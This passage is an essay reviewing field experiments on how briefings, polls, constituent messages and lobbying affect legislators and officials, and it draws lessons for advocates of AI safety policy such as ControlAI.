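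Expertise may also help lobbyists connect with politicians from the other party. Politicians are mostly connected to lobbyists from their own party, but specialists were more likely than generalists to have connections across party lines. This is only slightly encouraging for a community that many Republicans regard as left-wing, because specialists from the opposite party made up under 8% of the average politician's connected lobbyists.

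### Briefings that changed positions

The practitioners' claim that argument does little has weaker support. *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018) describes three experiments in a Southern state legislature (the region is given in the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*).

Zelizer worked there as an intern for the Veterans Caucus, a bipartisan group of legislators, and briefed 76 legislators individually. Each briefing covered four bills, which Zelizer had drawn at random from a list of 16, and used a short report on the problem, the current law and the cost. Legislators cosponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others. The published version, *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (Zelizer 2018), describes this as an increase of 60%. That is about 16 extra cosponsorships from 76 meetings, or one for every five.

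One bill contained a serious drafting error, which the briefings criticized. Legislators briefed on the bill were about 17 percentage points less likely to vote for it. This is only one bill, and Zelizer singled it out afterwards, but the result suggests that legislators listened to what the intern said and weren't just being agreeable. The sponsor had corrected the error before the vote, so some legislators seem to have held on to an objection that no longer applied. An advocate who shows offices a careless first draft may lose support even after fixing the text.

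The briefings mostly worked on legislators who were already inclined to agree. Zelizer measured that inclination by how often a legislator had cosponsored other bills by the same sponsor. Among legislators with an average level of support for the sponsor, a briefing raised cosponsorship from 5.1% to 10.7%. It made almost no difference among those who rarely supported the sponsor.

The conditions were also very favourable. Nearly everyone likes veterans, none of the state's 579 registered lobbyists represented them, and the legislature had abolished its veterans committee, so legislators had few other places to learn about the bills. The briefer also came from a caucus that legislators trusted, a position more like a fellow's than a visiting advocate's. Zelizer thinks a one-page report probably wouldn't change a US senator's mind about a prominent subject. He later ran four lobbying experiments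 in two state legislatures with Matthew Camp and Michael Schwam-Baird, and they found no effect on legislators' positions.

So a briefing can change what legislators do, but mainly when they are sympathetic, trust the source and face no opposition. The five offices that didn't know whistleblower laws left out AI developers may have been in roughly this position, unlike an office that has just heard from Nvidia.

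Information also spread between officemates. Many of the legislators shared office suites, and Zelizer looked at those who had not been briefed on a bill but whose officemate had. After adding a second year of data, Zelizer estimated that having a briefed officemate was nearly 80% as effective as a direct briefing. The effect appeared only for bills that reached the floor, presumably because legislators don't ask a colleague's opinion until they have to vote. Zelizer (2019), in *When one state legislator changes their position expect others to follow*, concludes that changing one legislator's mind can lead others to change theirs.

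García Martínez credited the same process for ControlAI's growth in Parliament. But legislators in Zelizer's state chose their own officemates, often friends from neighbouring districts. An earlier study used the random allocation of offices in the US Congress and found no sign that members with neighbouring offices influenced each other. Influence seems to depend on friendship, and outsiders can't easily see which legislators are friends.

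In the last experiment, a bipartisan caucus of first-term members picked bills at random to discuss at its meetings. Normally these legislators were less willing to support a bill from the other party, even when its sponsor's general views were no further from their own than a same-party colleague's. Discussing the bill nearly removed this reluctance. One-to-one briefings had mostly swayed people who already leaned towards the sponsor, so an advocate who needs votes from both parties might do better to bring members of both together to discuss the bill.

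### Proven policies that nobody adopts

Mayors can often act on what they learn without anyone else's vote. For *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran two experiments with Brazilian municipalities, working with the national association that thousands of them belong to.

In one of the experiments, 764 officials could buy the results of a study of early childhood programmes with tickets for a lottery whose prize was a trip to the United States. They gave up tickets worth about $36 on average, and more for larger studies. Most changed their estimates after seeing the results, but about a quarter didn't.

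The other experiment tested whether telling mayors about research changes what their municipalities do. The researchers invited a random 881 of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on reminder letters to taxpayers, which several trials had found to increase payment. Attending raised a municipality's chance of using such letters one to two years later by 10 percentage points, from 32% in the comparison group. Because only about 38% of the invited mayors came, this amounts to about four extra municipalities using the letters for every 100 invitations.

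Mayors who couldn't run again were as likely to adopt the letters as those who could. This counts somewhat against the view that politicians act only on electoral incentives, although adopting letters that bring in tax revenue takes little political sacrifice. Hjort and colleagues acknowledge that the session may only have reminded mayors about the letters, or that a recommendation without evidence might have worked as well.

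American cities made little use of evidence from their own trials. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 trials that 30 cities had run with a specialist team, testing changes to things like letters and emails to residents. The cities had helped design the trials and had already agreed to the changes, but they adopted the tested version in only 27% of cases. According to Collins, in *The illusion of evidence-based nudges*, cities adopted 30% of the changes that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had apparently made things worse.

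The best predictor of adoption was whether the city had been sending the letter or email before the trial. Staff could put new wording into an existing mailing, but a new letter required somebody to take on the job of sending it every year. Cost isn't a good explanation, because DellaVigna and colleagues found in their 2022 working paper that the pattern also held for electronic messages, which cost nothing extra to send. Both experts and practitioners had predicted more adoption than occurred, so even people with experience of government overestimated how much cities would act on evidence.

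The two studies are consistent if adoption depends mostly on how little anyone has to change. A Brazilian mayor can order a reminder added to the tax collection a town already does. For AI policy, this favours asking an agency or committee to change something it already does. A request to add two questions on loss of control to an annual report would probably be more likely to succeed than a request for a new report, even if the evidence for both is equally good. The same reasoning supports attaching provisions to bills that Congress passes every year.

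A frontier licensing law has none of these advantages. It needs hundreds of people to agree and a new body to run it, and wealthy companies will oppose it. No experiment here tested persuasion under those conditions, so the practitioners could be right about such laws even if they are wrong about smaller requests.

### Polls, emails and telephone calls

Staffers often misjudge what constituents want, and accurate polling can change how legislators vote. In 2008 the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about spending proposals that the governor had put to a special session of the legislature. They gave a random half of the legislators the results for their districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted.

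Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter later tried something similar on a much larger scale, inviting 2,346 American legislators to look up local opinion on a website. Despite repeated reminders, only 11% did, and they were no better afterwards at estimating their constituents' opinions.

Timing may explain the difference. New Mexico's legislators received a polling figure on a vote they were about to cast, while Kalla and Porter offered general information that arrived among offices' other email. An advocate with a district poll on AI should probably present it in a meeting about a particular bill, shortly before the office has to decide. Butler and Nickerson also reported both favourable and unfavourable results, and a safety group that shows offices only the favourable districts can't expect the same trust.

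Messages from constituents have also increased legislators' support for bills. In New Hampshire, Daniel Bergan worked with groups campaigning for smoke-free workplaces, whose supporters emailed randomly selected state legislators. The emails raised support in key votes by about 20 percentage points. In a later experiment in Michigan, telephone calls from constituents about an anti-bullying bill raised support by about 12 points. These effects are surprisingly large and suggest that legislators pay more attention to constituents' messages than cynics assume.

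The New Hampshire results may not carry over to Congress. A member of the state's 400-seat lower house represents only a few thousand people and has no personal staff, so even ten emails stand out. A US representative has about 760,000 constituents and employs someone to sort the mail, much of it form letters. In one survey, most congressional staff said that fewer than 50 personal messages could be enough to make an undecided office consider a request. But staff were describing their own behavior, and considering a request takes little effort. ControlAI's count of messages from Americans doesn't show whether messages sway Congress either, since the group didn't choose the recipients at random.

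Bergan's exact figures may not hold elsewhere, but legislators responded to voters on issues that few people would have named as the most important in an election. Practitioners who dismiss AI because voters rank it low may be overlooking that such an issue can still produce enough messages to move an undecided member, particularly if nobody is writing in on the other side.

### Most lobbying changes nothing

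Experiments deal with small decisions. The best evidence on final outcomes is *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry, Marie Hojnacki, David Kimball and Beth Leech. They took a random sample of 98 issues that lobbyists were working on in Washington, interviewed people on the different sides, and followed each issue for up to four years. Policy didn't change on about 60% of the issues, but when it did change, it often changed a lot.

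Money predicted which side won a lobbying fight less well than most people would guess, partly because rich organisations were often on both sides. Another reason is that existing policy already reflects the influence of groups that were powerful in the past, so those groups have less left to ask for. The side defending the status quo had a large advantage, since it only had to block a change at one step in a long process.

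Federal AI policy since 2025 has mostly followed this pattern. Opponents of state AI rules, supporters of a frontier safety law and the sponsor of the GAIN AI Act all wanted Congress to pass legislation, and none of them succeeded, regardless of their money or experience. The main exception is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, where hardly anyone defended the status quo.

Established lobbies with large budgets also usually fail to get the changes they want, which is one more reason not to blame a failed bill on a newcomer's inexperience. The finding also makes Brad Carson's stories about phone calls from rich companies harder to assess, because most of the bills that such calls supposedly stopped would have failed anyway. But an average over 98 issues can't rule out that money decided a particular one. For AI developers, the status quo is a country with few binding federal rules, so they benefit from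 inertia without spending money on lobbying.

### Helping allies instead of persuading opponents

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which persuasion doesn't easily explain. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) proposes that lobbyists are helping allies who care about more issues than they have time for. Research, political intelligence and draft text from lobbyists would let these legislators do more on an issue without changing their goals.

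Suppose an office has 100 hours of staff time a month and spends 20 of them on AI. If an outside group's help makes each of those hours twice as productive, the office gets the equivalent of 40 hours' work on AI. An office that spends no time on AI gets nothing from the same help. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, which benefits only people who also put in their own money.

If the theory is right, Orpheus's four interested staffers were worth more than the other 50 or so combined. The theory also explains why some offices kept asking for draft legislation. They needed labour, and visitors who brought only a better explanation of the risk had misunderstood what the offices lacked. Practitioners would agree, although they tend to describe it as a matter of relationships.

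Zelizer's briefings partly support the subsidy theory, because they worked best on legislators who already leaned towards the sponsor. But they also made legislators less likely to vote for the flawed bill, which a pure subsidy wouldn't have done. Legislators do change their minds because of what they learn, and the theory was never meant to explain every meeting.

Helping existing allies doesn't create new ones, which is a problem for the safety community because Orpheus found few offices in 2023 that were ready to take a serious part in AI legislation. A group that followed Hall and Deardorff strictly would have worked with those offices and ignored the rest of Congress. ControlAI did nearly the opposite in Britain, writing to everyone, and found many previously unknown supporters. A sensible approach might be to search widely while few legislators have a position, then spend most of the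 time on those who have shown they will do some of the work themselves.

### Experiments on AI policy

At least one field experiment has dealt with AI policy directly. For a paper published in 2023, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, to email more than 7,000 state legislators' offices. They randomly varied whether the email contained expert information or a story, and whether it framed AI as an ethical or economic issue. They tracked who clicked links to further material or signed up for an event. Stories drew about as much engagement as expert information, and both drew more than a plainer message.

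This should interest newcomers who assume that officials want data above all, but a click is weak evidence of how a legislator will vote. The researchers also sent their emails before most legislators had used a chatbot or heard from an AI lobbyist. The same emails might do worse now because many more groups are writing about AI, or better because more offices are looking for something to do about it.

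Congress is too small for many experiments of this sort. If a briefing doubled the share of members who cosponsor an AI bill from 5% to 10%, a researcher would need about 430 members in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect, and Congress has only 535. This is partly why Zelizer used 16 bills at once, which made it possible to compare the same legislator across bills.

Groups that brief legislators could still learn much more than they do. ControlAI can't write to a whole parliament in one week, so in the next country it enters, it could draw lots to decide whom to invite first, then compare signatures between that group and the rest before inviting the others. If colleagues of the early group picked up most of the effect second-hand, as officemates did in Zelizer's study, the briefings would look less useful than they were. Drawing lots among regions or state delegations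 instead of individual legislators would reduce that problem but leave fewer units to compare.
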